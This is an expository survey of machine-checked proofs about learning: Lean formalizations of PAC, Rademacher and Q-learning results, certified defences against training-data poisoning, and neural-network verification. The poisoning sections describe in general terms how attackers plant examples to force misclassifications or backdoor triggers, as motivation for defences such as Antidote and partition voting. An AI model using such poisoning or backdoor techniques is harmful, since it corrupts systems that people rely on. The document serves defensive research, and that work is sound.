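A proof assistant treats a proof as a manipulation of symbols. Chevallier (2024), in *Verification using Formalised Mathematics and Theorem Proving of Reinforcement and Deep Learning*, gives the example of a rule that turns "P or Q, but not both" and "Q" into "not P". The rule works whatever P and Q mean, so a program can apply it using only the form of the sentences. Isabelle, the assistant Chevallier uses, stores theorems in a special data type, and only the inference rules can create a value of that type. A bug in a proof-search tool may make the tool fail, but the tool can't produce a false theorem, because it must use the same rules. In Lean, a small program called the kernel provides similar protection by rechecking the complete proof at the end.

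Users have to trust the kernel, although it is small enough for outsiders to read, and the axioms. Lean lets anyone declare a new axiom, or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. An added axiom can unexpectedly contradict existing definitions. For example, Lean's mathematical library sets x/0 = 0 for every number x, so that division always gives an answer. Somebody who didn't know this might add the axiom that x/x = 1 for every x. Setting x = 0 then gives 0 = 1, from which Lean can prove anything, including that a given learner never makes a mistake.

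Finally, users have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. In Lean, one might write the bound for Laplace's rule as

for all n and k with k ≤ n, |(k + 1)/(n + 2) − k/n| ≤ 1/(n + 2)

The earlier proof left out the empty record, but Lean would accept the statement for that record too. With n = k = 0, the left side is |1/2 − 0| and the right side is 1/2. The theorem is correct, but a reader could take it to mean that an empty record has an observed frequency of 0.

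### Decision stumps

Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, used Lean to check a result from the first chapters of machine learning textbooks. A decision stump is a yes-or-no rule with a single threshold. In their example, a patient has a disease if the level of a blood protein is at most t, and a scientist estimates t from patients whose status she knows. The learner returns the highest level among the sick patients, or 0 if there are none. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, so the PAC formula for finite classes doesn't apply.

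The estimate is never above t, so the classifier errs only on patients between the estimate and t. The usual proof uses an interval that ends at t and contains exactly a fraction ε of the population. (If at most a fraction ε of people are sick, the error can't exceed ε anyway.) If at least one training patient falls in the interval, the error is at most ε. The probability that none of the n patients falls in it is (1 − ε)^n, so 688 patients are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001.

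Two of the three textbooks that Tassarotti and colleagues consulted make a mistake here, because an interval containing exactly a fraction ε of the population may not exist. Suppose the test returns only 0 or 1, each half the time, and t is 0.5. An interval that ends at 0.5 then contains either half the population or nobody, never exactly a quarter. Starting the interval at θ, the highest point from which it still contains at least a fraction ε, fixes the proof. The interval contains at least ε when θ is included, so some training patient is likely enough to fall inside it, and at most ε when θ is excluded, so the errors stay within the limit. Proving that θ has both properties was the hardest part of the formalization.

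Data on a computer always resemble the counterexample, because a 64-bit number has finitely many possible values and some of them must have positive probability. The textbook argument can therefore fail for such data. The corrected theorem holds for every distribution.

Textbooks also tend to skip measurability. Only measurable sets have probabilities, so the set of training samples on which a learner does badly must be measurable. Proofs of measurability took up about a quarter of the formalization. Measurability also affected the definition of the learner, which returns a threshold in Lean rather than a classifier because there is no standard choice of measurable sets for functions in general.

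The paper also shows how easily a prose statement can differ from the formal one. In the prose, n examples are enough when n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) − 1. The Lean theorem contains the same formula, but a Lean vector labelled n has n + 1 entries in this project, so the prose bound is one example too low. With ε = 1/2 and δ = 1/4, the prose bound is a single example. If everybody in the population is sick and protein levels vary continuously, one example misses the upper half of the population with probability 1/2, twice the permitted δ. An error of one example makes no practical difference, but Lean couldn't have caught it because Lean doesn't check the prose.

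### Larger classes

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, prove a bound that covers many hypothesis classes at once. To calculate the Rademacher complexity of a class, take n examples and give each one a random sign, +1 or −1. Find the function in the class whose outputs correlate best with the signs, and average this best correlation over all 2^n patterns of signs. A class that can match random signs can also match accidents in the training data. Let R be the average complexity over random samples, and suppose every output lies between −b and b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

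largest gap ≤ 2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

A function's gap is the difference between its average on the sample and its true average. If the function is a loss, the gap is the difference between training error and true error.

Sonoda and colleagues also prove that R is at most 1/√n for linear predictors whose weights and inputs both have length at most 1. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.001, the two terms are 0.02 and 0.037, so every predictor's average output on the sample is within about 0.057 of its true average.

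The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from one distribution. The class must also be countable, or its functions must vary continuously with parameters from a separable, first-countable space, such as vectors of real weights. This requirement is again about measurability, because the largest of uncountably many gaps may not have a well-defined probability. Continuity lets the proof replace the class with a countable part of it.

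This bound has to hold for every function in the class, including those no sensible learner would return. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, formalize sharper methods that consider only functions near the best one, and apply them to least-squares regression. An AI agent wrote the Lean proofs from human plans. The proofs are about 30,000 lines long and contain no "sorry" and no added axioms.

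According to the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, a class of yes-or-no classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Stumps have VC dimension 1 because a threshold can label any one patient sick or healthy, but it can't label the patient with the lower value healthy and the one with the higher value sick. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* (Gupta, 2026) reports a Lean 4 proof of the theorem, in a library of 354 theorems and 21,728 lines with no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

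Gupta's new result weakens a measurability requirement. The standard proof draws two samples and bounds the probability that some classifier's error rates on them differ by more than ε. Krapp and Wirth pointed out in 2024 that this event must have a well-defined probability, and they required it to be a Borel set, meaning one that can be built from simple sets in countably many steps. Gupta shows that it is enough for the event to match a measurable set except on a set of probability zero.

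To show that the weaker condition covers more classes, Gupta starts from a set A of real numbers that is a projection of a Borel set but is not Borel itself. Each classifier in the class labels one member of A positive and everything else negative, except for one that labels everything negative. Every classifier is simple and the VC dimension is at most 1, but the event for the whole class, like A, is not Borel. Such a class is unlikely to be used in practice. Gupta says that neural networks, decision trees of bounded depth and other classes in practical use satisfy both conditions, so the weaker condition makes no difference for them.

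Gupta also claims more in prose than the Lean theorem proves. The prose lists nine conditions, one of which is only sufficient for learnability. The Lean theorem connects five: PAC learnability, finite VC dimension, a finite compression scheme, vanishing Rademacher complexity and slow growth in the number of possible labellings. The prose list also includes learning without a perfect candidate, which is the usual case in practice. That Lean theorem doesn't include this case, although it follows on paper. An example about rectangles, which Lean has not checked, repeats the old mistake of choosing strips with probability "exactly ε/4". The document marks which statements correspond to Lean code, so readers can tell them from the rest.

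### Q-learning

The theorems so far assume independent examples, but when a system acts, each observation depends on what came before. Van Wesel and Goodloe's gearbox controller relied on the theorem that Q-learning converges, and Zhang has now proved a version of that theorem in Lean 4.

Q-learning keeps a table with an entry q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s, where each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ below 1. Suppose that at step t the action earns reward r and leads to state s′. The learner then changes one entry:

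q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α_t [r + γ max_b q(s′, b) − q(s, a)]

The bracket is the difference between a fresh estimate and the old one, and the step size α_t controls how far the entry moves. If the old estimate is 10, the fresh one is 12 and the step size is 0.1, the new entry is 10.2.

Zhang proves that the whole table converges to the best achievable values with probability 1, under these conditions:

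- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The learner chooses its actions by a fixed policy, which may be random.
- Under that policy, the learner can get from any state-action pair to any other, and its returns to a pair don't follow a fixed cycle.
- The step size is α_t = 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1.

The proof measures the table's distance from the correct one by a single number z. On average, z changes from one stage to the next according to

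next z ≤ (1 − T)z + CT²

where T is the step size for that stage and C is a constant. The first term shrinks the error and the second adds noise. If the step sizes add up to infinity, the shrinking eventually removes any initial error. If their squares have a finite sum, the noise dies out as well. Both are true for any ν above 1/2 and up to 1. The stricter limit of 2/3 comes from Zhang's treatment of dependent observations, which examines the table only at widely spaced times, and Zhang calls it an artifact of the proof technique. With independent samples, the Lean proof allows any positive step sizes that meet the two conditions on sums.

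One formula for an expected future update, which Zhang considers straightforward for a human reader, took about 1,000 of the project's 10,000 lines of Lean. Chevallier had earlier worked toward the same goal by using Isabelle to prove Dvoretzky's theorem, a general result about noisy updates. Zhang argues that this left a difficult gap, because for the modern update rule one must also show that the learner returns to every state and action often enough for each entry's own step sizes to add up to infinity.

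These conditions exclude much of what engineers do. A gearbox controller with a fixed policy has to keep trying bad gears at the same rate forever, whereas a practical one gradually favours the gears that work. Zhang expects that covering policies that change during learning will require major changes to the proof framework. The conditions also exclude constant step sizes, because their squares add up to infinity.

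Large applications replace the table with a neural network, which the theorem doesn't cover either. Zhang also proves a companion result for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates values by a weighted sum of features. The result assumes the same step sizes, a finite chain of states that meets the conditions above, and that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. The weights converge to a definite limit, but the resulting values can be wrong if the features can't express the right ones. The method evaluates a fixed policy and does not look for a better one.

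Neural-network training is even harder to verify. Zhang mentions Optlib, a Lean library with proofs about gradient descent and related methods, but those methods involve no randomness. Zhang's argument applies only when there is a single point for the estimates to approach. A neural network usually has many equally good settings, because swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the output unchanged.

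### Proofs about the code

Tassarotti and colleagues describe two older projects that tried to verify software people could run. One of them, Certigrad, which Selsam and colleagues built in Lean in 2017, computes gradients for models that contain random steps. Its main theorem is that these gradients are unbiased, meaning that their average over the random draws is the true gradient. Suppose a training set has two examples, with gradients 2 and 6. A program that picks one of them with equal probability returns 2 or 6, which average to the true gradient, 4. If a bug made it pick the second example twice as often as the first, the average would be about 4.7. A test could easily miss the bug because each output would still look normal, but the proof would fail.

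The theorem doesn't show that training ends with a good model. Selsam and colleagues also assumed some basic mathematical facts as axioms. They conceded that errors in these axioms could make the system inconsistent, but argued that writing the proofs still removes mistakes from the rest of the program. This seems right to me, but relying on unproved axioms makes Certigrad a very good debugging method rather than a full proof.

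MLCert (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) uses Rocq, then called Coq, to bound the error of a trained network. The proof requires either a finite hypothesis class or a separate test set, and it covers only discrete distributions. Bagnall and Stewart added two known inequalities from probability theory as axioms, and applied the result to small networks with quantized weights, each of which can take only a few values.

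Sonoda and colleagues object that a finite class excludes most modern models, whose weights are real numbers. On a computer, however, stored weights have finitely many values and stored data have a discrete distribution, so requiring a finite class and a discrete distribution doesn't rule out any actual program. The bigger problem is that the bound grows with the size of the network. With 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.1 million examples. With a separate test set, about 1,400 examples are enough for a network of any size, because nobody changes the network after drawing the test data, but the result then applies only to that trained model and not to the learner.

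More recent projects connect proofs to ordinary training software. Chevallier and Matthew Whyte used Isabelle to define a loss function that measures how well a path satisfies a requirement in linear temporal logic, such as "reach the door and never touch the wall". They proved the function sound, generated code from the Isabelle definitions, and used that code to train a network in PyTorch, a standard machine learning framework. The proof does not cover the network or the rest of PyTorch.

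Training needs gradients, so the loss function replaces "maximum" and "minimum" with smooth versions. The soundness proof holds in the limit as the smooth versions approach the originals, but at any fixed amount of smoothing the value can be slightly off. For example, when the smoothing parameter is 0.1, one common smooth maximum of 0 and 0 is about 0.07 instead of 0.

TorchLean covers more of the network's computation. George and colleagues verify reverse-mode differentiation, the method behind backpropagation, for the programs their system supports, though computing a correct gradient is only one part of a training step. They also define tensor arithmetic both exactly and with finite precision, which lets users state theorems about rounded numbers in Lean.

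### From the theorem to an actual run

Zhang's theorem describes what happens in the limit, but every actual run stops. A program that left its table at zero for the first billion steps before starting Q-learning would still converge. Judging how good the table is after a given number of steps requires a convergence rate. Zhang considers rates a straightforward extension but left them for later work. The theorems about stumps and Rademacher complexity, by contrast, hold for a stated number of examples.

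Rounding can make a convergence theorem false for the program. In the standard 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, so rounding to the nearest one discards any change smaller than half of that. In Q-learning with ν = 0.8, if the bracket in the update rule is never larger than 1, then after about 13,800 steps the updates are too small to change an entry of 1.5, even if 1.5 is the wrong value. With 32-bit numbers this happens after about 1.1 billion steps, and with 64-bit numbers after about 10^20, which no run will reach. None of the convergence proofs above covers rounded arithmetic, even for a small table. The stump learner never has to round, because it only compares numbers and returns one of them (or 0).

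Randomness is another idealization. Tassarotti and colleagues, Sonoda and colleagues, and Zhang prove theorems about ideal probability distributions, while programs usually rely on pseudo-random generators. A generator that starts from a 32-bit seed can produce at most 4.3 billion different runs. There are 6.2 billion ways to order 13 training examples, so a program that shuffles them with this generator cannot produce some of the orders. None of the three projects proves, for a learner of any size, that its theorems still hold with a pseudo-random generator. Nor can any proof about software establish that the training data are independent draws.

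Chevallier notes that engineers used Isabelle to verify an entire operating system kernel, seL4, and found a number of bugs in the process. CompCert, a verified compiler, preserves the meaning of C programs. A programmer could write the stump learner in C and compile it with CompCert today, but CompCert can't compile the Python frameworks and specialized libraries that most training software uses.

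Programs that run on parallel hardware are harder to verify because the order of additions affects the result. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, so adding 1 twice gives 2048, but adding the two ones first gives 2050. If a graphics processor adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, two runs on the same record can return different models. The program then computes a function of the record only if we count the order of the additions as part of the record. TorchLean does not solve this problem, because its code for graphics processors is not verified.

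The main obstacle to verifying larger learners is the system that trains them, including the optimizer, the processor code, the communication between thousands of chips and the handling of data. The number of parameters is a smaller obstacle, because a general proof about backpropagation can cover a network of any size, just as the algebra for Laplace's rule covers a record of any length. Among the projects here, MLCert's small quantized networks are the largest learned models with a machine-checked link from an error bound to the stored network, and that link depends on added axioms. Nobody appears to have published a comparable proof for the training of a current language model.

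## Can a proof cover every training set close to the one in hand?

Researchers have got further with real training procedures by proving a smaller claim, which covers only the records near a given one. Take the training set D that a team actually has, and one input x. The claim is that

for every D′ within r changes of D, L(D′)(x) = L(D)(x)

where L(D)(x) is the prediction that the trained model L(D) makes for x. Depending on the method, a change can be an added example, a removed one or an altered one. In effect, the specification for all these neighbouring records is the answer the learner gave on D, and ε is 0.

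The main reason to want such a proof is data poisoning. People who collect training data from the web or from crowdworkers can't check every example, so an attacker may be able to plant a few. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to force particular misclassifications. If the claim holds for r = 100 added or removed examples, an attacker can't have changed this prediction by planting up to 100 examples, whatever they were.

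Retraining on every neighbour is hopeless. A set of 1,000 examples has about 10^23 subsets with up to 10 examples missing.

### Running a learner on many datasets at once

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) introduced Antidote, the first tool to prove such a claim for a standard learner. Antidote works on decision trees, which classify an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. To build a tree, the learner picks the question that splits the training examples into the two groups with the least mixed labels, then does the same within each group, down to a fixed depth. The prediction for x is the majority label in the group where x ends up.

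Their small example has 13 numbers, each labeled black or white. The best question for splitting them is "is it at most 10?". For nine numbers, seven white and two black, the answer is yes. The other four are all black. Since 5 falls in the mostly white group, the tree classifies it as white. Suppose that an attacker planted up to two of the 13 numbers. There are then 92 possible clean sets, and reasoning about them all together is quicker than building 92 trees. The same question remains the best whichever two numbers are removed. The share of white in the "yes" group ranges from 5/7, if both missing numbers are white, to 1, if both are black. White always has the majority, so 5 is classified as white on all 92 sets.

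Antidote automates this reasoning. It describes a whole collection of datasets by a pair (T, n), meaning T with at most n examples missing, and runs the learner on the pair:

1. For each possible question, compute the lowest and highest score it could get on any dataset in the collection.
2. Keep every question that might be the best one for some dataset.
3. For each of these questions, keep the examples on the same side as x. Merge the results into a single pair that covers all of them.
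4. Repeat down to the full depth, then compute a range for each label's share. If one label's lowest share is above the highest share of every other label, the prediction is the same on every dataset.

This technique is called abstract interpretation. It is sound, meaning it never proves a false claim, because each step includes every dataset that could arise. But each step may also include datasets that could not arise, and these can prevent it from proving a true claim, so the method is incomplete.

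Merging loses the most precision. In one of the paper's examples, the pair is nine numbers with at most one missing, the input is 4, and the learner might split on either "at most 3" or "at most 4". The input fails the first test and passes the second, and merging the two results gives the same nine numbers with up to five missing. Antidote can instead keep the alternatives in a list, which is more precise but uses more time and memory.

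Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on five datasets, ranging from 120 flowers to 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens, with trees up to four questions deep. On the greyscale digits, trees two questions deep were 97.6% accurate. For 38 of 100 test images, Antidote proved that up to 64 planted examples, about 0.5% of the data, could not have changed the prediction. The proofs took about 800 seconds on average. With trees three questions deep, every attempt that used the list exceeded the one-hour limit, even with only 0.05% of the data poisoned.

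Black-and-white images were easier. With three questions and 64 planted examples, the list version certified 52 of 100 images, taking 32 seconds and 1,650 MB of memory on average. The merged version took 0.7 seconds and 150 MB but certified only 15. Neither version changes the learner, so the proofs do not reduce its accuracy.

A proof can fail even when the ranges aren't too loose. On the flower data, a tree with one question leaves a group split evenly between two species, so a single missing example really could change the answer.

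Antidote considers only subsets of T, so it covers attackers who planted examples but not those who deleted or altered them. If an attacker flipped a label, for instance, the clean dataset contains an example that isn't in T.

### Letting many models vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, took the opposite approach and redesigned the learner so that the proof only requires counting. Their method, DPA for short, works as follows:

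1. Assign each training example to one of k parts by a fixed formula that uses only the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by k and take the remainder.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. For a new input, let every model vote, and return the label with the most votes.

The formula that assigns an example to a part must depend only on that example. If the parts were consecutive blocks of a list, inserting one example at the top would push others across the boundaries and could affect every model.

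With the fixed formula, adding or removing one example changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose that there are 50 models, of which 31 vote "stop sign", 12 vote "yield sign" and 7 vote for other signs. The most an attacker can do with one change is to turn a "stop" vote into a "yield" vote, which shortens the lead by two. After nine changes the score is 22 to 21 and "stop" still wins. After ten it could be 21 to 22. The certified radius is therefore nine, which is half the lead, rounded down. (The exact formula has a small correction for ties.)

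Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another. The same vote therefore certifies the prediction against nine additions or removals but only four arbitrary alterations.

Levine and Feizi also give a variant, SS-DPA, for attackers who can only flip labels. It assigns images to parts without looking at their labels, so a flipped label affects only one vote. A 31–12 vote therefore withstands nine flips. Each model can also learn from all the images with their labels removed. This makes the models much more accurate, but the guarantee then depends on the images being genuine.

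The proof doesn't use the models' internals, so they can be networks of any size. It does require that training on the same part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples and fix the random seeds. An implementation must also fix the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers. Otherwise, a model's vote could change even if the attacker never touched its part.

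The table gives results for DPA on handwritten digits (MNIST, 60,000 training images), small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10, 50,000) and German traffic signs (GTSRB, 39,209). The last column is the number of additions or removals at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
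|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

The radius can't exceed half the number of models, so a large radius needs many models, each trained on little data. With 3,000 models on MNIST, each is trained on about 20 digits and is wrong half the time, yet the vote is right on 93.4% of test images. On CIFAR-10, DPA protects half the test images against nine examples in 50,000, but its accuracy is over 20 percentage points below that of ordinary networks trained on all the photographs, which are more than 90% accurate.

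SS-DPA with 1,000 models, which certifies only against label flips, has 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certified radius of 392 flips. A special form of it for telling ones from sevens certifies every image it classifies correctly, 95.5% of the test set, against 5,952 flipped labels out of 13,007. Presumably the two digits form separate groups even without labels, so the labels are needed only to identify which group is which digit.

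Training 3,000 MNIST models at 0.27 minutes each takes 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, although the models can train in parallel. Every prediction then requires running all 3,000.

Several later methods build on the same idea. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) assigns each training example to several models in a way that makes the certificates from voting larger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting also protects against backdoors, where an attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input. The protection holds as long as the pattern wouldn't cause errors in models trained on clean data.

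There may be little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that a learner that needs n clean examples to predict accurately can tolerate only N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. A learner that needs 1,000 photographs could tolerate roughly 50 poisoned ones in CIFAR-10. If the conjecture is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as any learner can. Better certificates would then have to come mostly from learners that need less data.

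The newest work replaces the fixed parts with randomness. In randomized smoothing, the prediction is the label most likely to be output by a model trained on a randomly disturbed version of the data. A small change to the data barely changes the label probabilities, so a large enough lead again certifies the prediction. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine random subsets of the data with random noise in features, labels and test inputs. Their framework uses an f-divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to bound how far an attacker can shift these probabilities. It allows any combination of limits on the number of corrupted examples, the size of each corruption and changes to the test input. Several earlier certificates are exact special cases.

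### Following every path that training could take

Another approach keeps a single network and computes a range for each weight that contains every value training could have produced. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *FullCert*, do this, as do Sosnin and colleagues, who extend the method of *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). At the start, each weight has a single known value. Each training step then goes like this:

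1. For every example in the batch, compute a range for the network's output, given the current ranges of the weights.
2. Work backwards to get a range for the example's gradient, the direction in which it would move each weight.
3. Combine these into a range for the average gradient, allowing for the corruptions the attacker could make.
4. Update both ends of each weight's range, using the worst gradient for each end.

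After the last step, the ranges contain every network that training could have reached. To certify the prediction for x, one computes a range for each label's score over all these networks. If the lowest score of the predicted label is above the highest score of every other label, no permitted corruption could have changed the prediction.

FullCert covers an attacker who can change every training example slightly, for instance by shifting each pixel within a small bound, and can change the test input as well. Abstract gradient training can also handle an attacker who replaces up to n examples with anything. Without clipping, a single replaced example could move the weights any distance, so the learner has to clip every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. The n replacements then contribute at most nκ/b to each entry of the average gradient over a batch of b examples, which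 is one reason larger batches give better certificates.

Sosnin and colleagues assume that the attacker can't affect the order of the examples, the initial weights, or settings such as the learning rate. A different random seed therefore needs a new certificate.

### Why the ranges widen

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and training moves it towards 1 by minimizing (w − 1)² with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient is 2(w − 1), so the new weight is 0.8w + 0.2. If poisoned examples in earlier steps have left w anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the rest of the data is clean, the true range of the new weight is 0.52 to 0.68. The width of the range has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.16 because training is repairing the damage.

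The range calculation gives a different answer. The gradient lies between −1.2 and −0.8. To cover every case, the calculation pairs the lowest weight with the smallest upward move, which gives 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.48, and the highest weight with the largest upward move, which gives 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72. The width of the range has grown to 0.24. No actual run produces these pairings, because the weight determines the gradient and the smallest move occurs only when w is 0.6. The calculation treats the two as independent. Each further step multiplies the true width by 0.8 and the computed width by 1.2. After 20 steps the true width is about 0.002 and the computed width is 7.7.

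Larger networks add other kinds of slack. The calculation picks the n most damaging examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker must choose one set for all the weights. It also allows n new corruptions in every batch.

Sosnin and colleagues measured how much of the width is slack. They trained a model with 10 weights on 128 points, over 14 batches, and allowed the attacker to flip one label. The simple ranges had a total width of 340 and took two seconds to compute. Calculating each batch exactly, but still ignoring the links between batches, reduced the width to 199 and took about five minutes. Treating all 14 batches as one problem reduced it to 15 and took 54 minutes. They also retrained the model once for each possible flip and found that every end of every exact range was reached by some flip, so more than 95% of the width of the simple ranges was slack.

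The exact calculation uses mixed-integer programming. It writes the whole training run as equations and inequalities, with yes-or-no variables for choices such as which labels the attacker flips, and a solver searches for the worst case. But describing the final weights by separate ranges loses a little precision, so some predictions that no flip could change remained uncertified. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general method that is both sound and complete for ordinary, unmodified training. A complete method would settle those remaining cases given enough time, but problems of this type are NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves all of them quickly.

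For larger models, Sosnin and colleagues use the simple ranges, which usually make training take less than twice as long. In their largest examples, they fine-tune a network while keeping most of it fixed. For one example, they trained a small image network with two convolutional layers on three of the four classes in a set of retinal scans. They then retrained its last layer in batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from the missing class. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the network before fine-tuning until at least 600 scans in each batch, a fifth of those from the new class, had wrong labels. They also certified error bounds for a network that predicts steering angles from road images, again with the convolutional layers fixed.

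On MNIST with flipped labels, the simple ranges took a few seconds, but the voting method gave stronger guarantees in every case tested. The 3,000 voting models reportedly need about 20 hours and 3,000 times the memory of ordinary training, though Levine and Feizi's own timings for SS-DPA come to about 8 hours, plus the time to learn features from the unlabelled images. Abstract gradient training works particularly poorly with more than two classes, and its certificates get weaker as networks get wider or deeper.

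The closest these methods have come to a language model appears to be a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative using features from GPT-2. The bounds cover the training of that network but not of GPT-2, which is fixed.

### One neighbourhood or all of them

Antidote and abstract gradient training have to run again whenever the training set changes. The theorem behind DPA holds for every training set, but its radius depends on the vote and is zero when a prediction wins by one vote.

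Differential privacy provides the same stability around every record. In the standard definition, given by Sosnin and colleagues, the probability of any outcome on one training set is at most e^ε times its probability on any other set that differs in one example, plus a small δ. (This ε measures privacy, not approximation.) With ε = 1 and δ = 0, changing one example can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 2.7. For ten examples the limit rises to about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. The learner also has to add noise to its training or its predictions, which usually reduces accuracy.

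### Stable predictions can be wrong

Sometimes it is enough to prove that a prediction is stable. When people demand that a company delete their data, the company would normally have to retrain its model without that data. If a certificate shows that retraining after up to n removals would leave the prediction for x unchanged, the company can keep using the old model for x until it receives more than n requests.

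Sosnin and colleagues distinguish two certificates. A prediction is certified stable if every model that training could have reached would make the same prediction, and certified correct if that prediction also matches the true label. For the certified changes in the table above, Levine and Feizi counted only images whose predictions were certified correct, which they could check because the test sets include true labels. When a system classifies something new, the true label isn't known yet, so the prediction can only be certified stable.

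A learner can easily be stable without learning anything. One that ignores its data and labels every digit a seven has a perfect certificate for every r, but it mislabels about nine digits in ten.

Even when a learner is good, the proof can certify its wrong answers. Suppose a patient is ill, but 31 of 50 models call the scan healthy, 12 call it diseased, and 7 give other answers. DPA certifies "healthy" against nine changes to the training data. This means that if a hospital noticed the error and added nine correctly labelled scans of the disease, it would still get the answer "healthy" for this patient.

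## Can a proof cover every input to a trained network?

Most neural-network verifiers leave training alone. They start from a finished network M, whose weights no longer change, and try to prove that

for every input x in a region X, M(x) is acceptable

The region might contain every position and speed at which two aircraft can approach each other, or every slightly altered version of one photograph. If the brightness of each of the 784 pixels in a small greyscale image can change by up to two levels in either direction, there are 5^784 versions, or about 10^548, which is too many to test.

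### A network with two neurons

Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and let a network compute

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose we want to prove an upper limit on y.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network, much as abstract gradient training does for weights. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, because y is the distance between x₁ and x₂ and never exceeds 1. The ranges allow both neurons to reach 1 together, although that would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂. Interval bounds are therefore sound but incomplete, meaning that they are always correct but can't prove every true claim, such as y ≤ 1.

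Splitting the region fixes this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 everywhere.

Better bounds can sometimes avoid the split. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. Applying this to both neurons gives

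y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

because the x terms cancel. This is linear bound propagation. It works better than plain ranges because the lines keep track of how both neurons depend on the same inputs.

Straight-line bounds aren't always tight enough. A network that computes ReLU(z) twice, with z = x₁ − x₂, and subtracts one copy from the other always outputs 0. To bound this output from above, we need an upper line for the first copy and a lower line for the second. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line, but even the best choice, α = 1/2, gives an upper bound of 1/2. Splitting on the sign of z gives a bound of exactly 0 in both cases.

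Branch and bound combines the two methods:

1. Compute bounds for the whole region. If they prove the claim, stop.
2. Search for an input that violates the claim. If one turns up, stop.
3. Otherwise, pick a ReLU whose input could have either sign, and split the region into the two cases.
4. Repeat for each case.

The search in step 2 can prevent a lot of wasted work, but it can't replace the other steps. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, point out that failing to find a violation doesn't guarantee that none exists.

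With exact arithmetic and enough time, this procedure can prove or disprove every claim of this kind about a ReLU network. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find its maximum exactly. A ReLU network has no loops and only finitely many combinations of signs, so this is possible even though no tool can decide correctness for all programs, as Urban and Miné note.

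### Why it can take so long

A network with 300 ReLUs has a finite number of sign combinations, but there can be up to 2^300 of them, or about 2 × 10^90. Good bounds rule out most of them early, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a violating input is NP-complete. A fast method for every network could therefore also be used to quickly solve many other problems that computer scientists believe are hard.

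Turning the logic puzzle 3-SAT into a network shows why. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network has one such neuron per clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum, which equals 1 only when every clause holds.

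However, a verifier considers all inputs between 0 and 1, and setting every variable to 1/2 would make all the clause neurons output 0. The second output is used to rule out such inputs. It sums x − ReLU(2x − 1), the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, over all the variables. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

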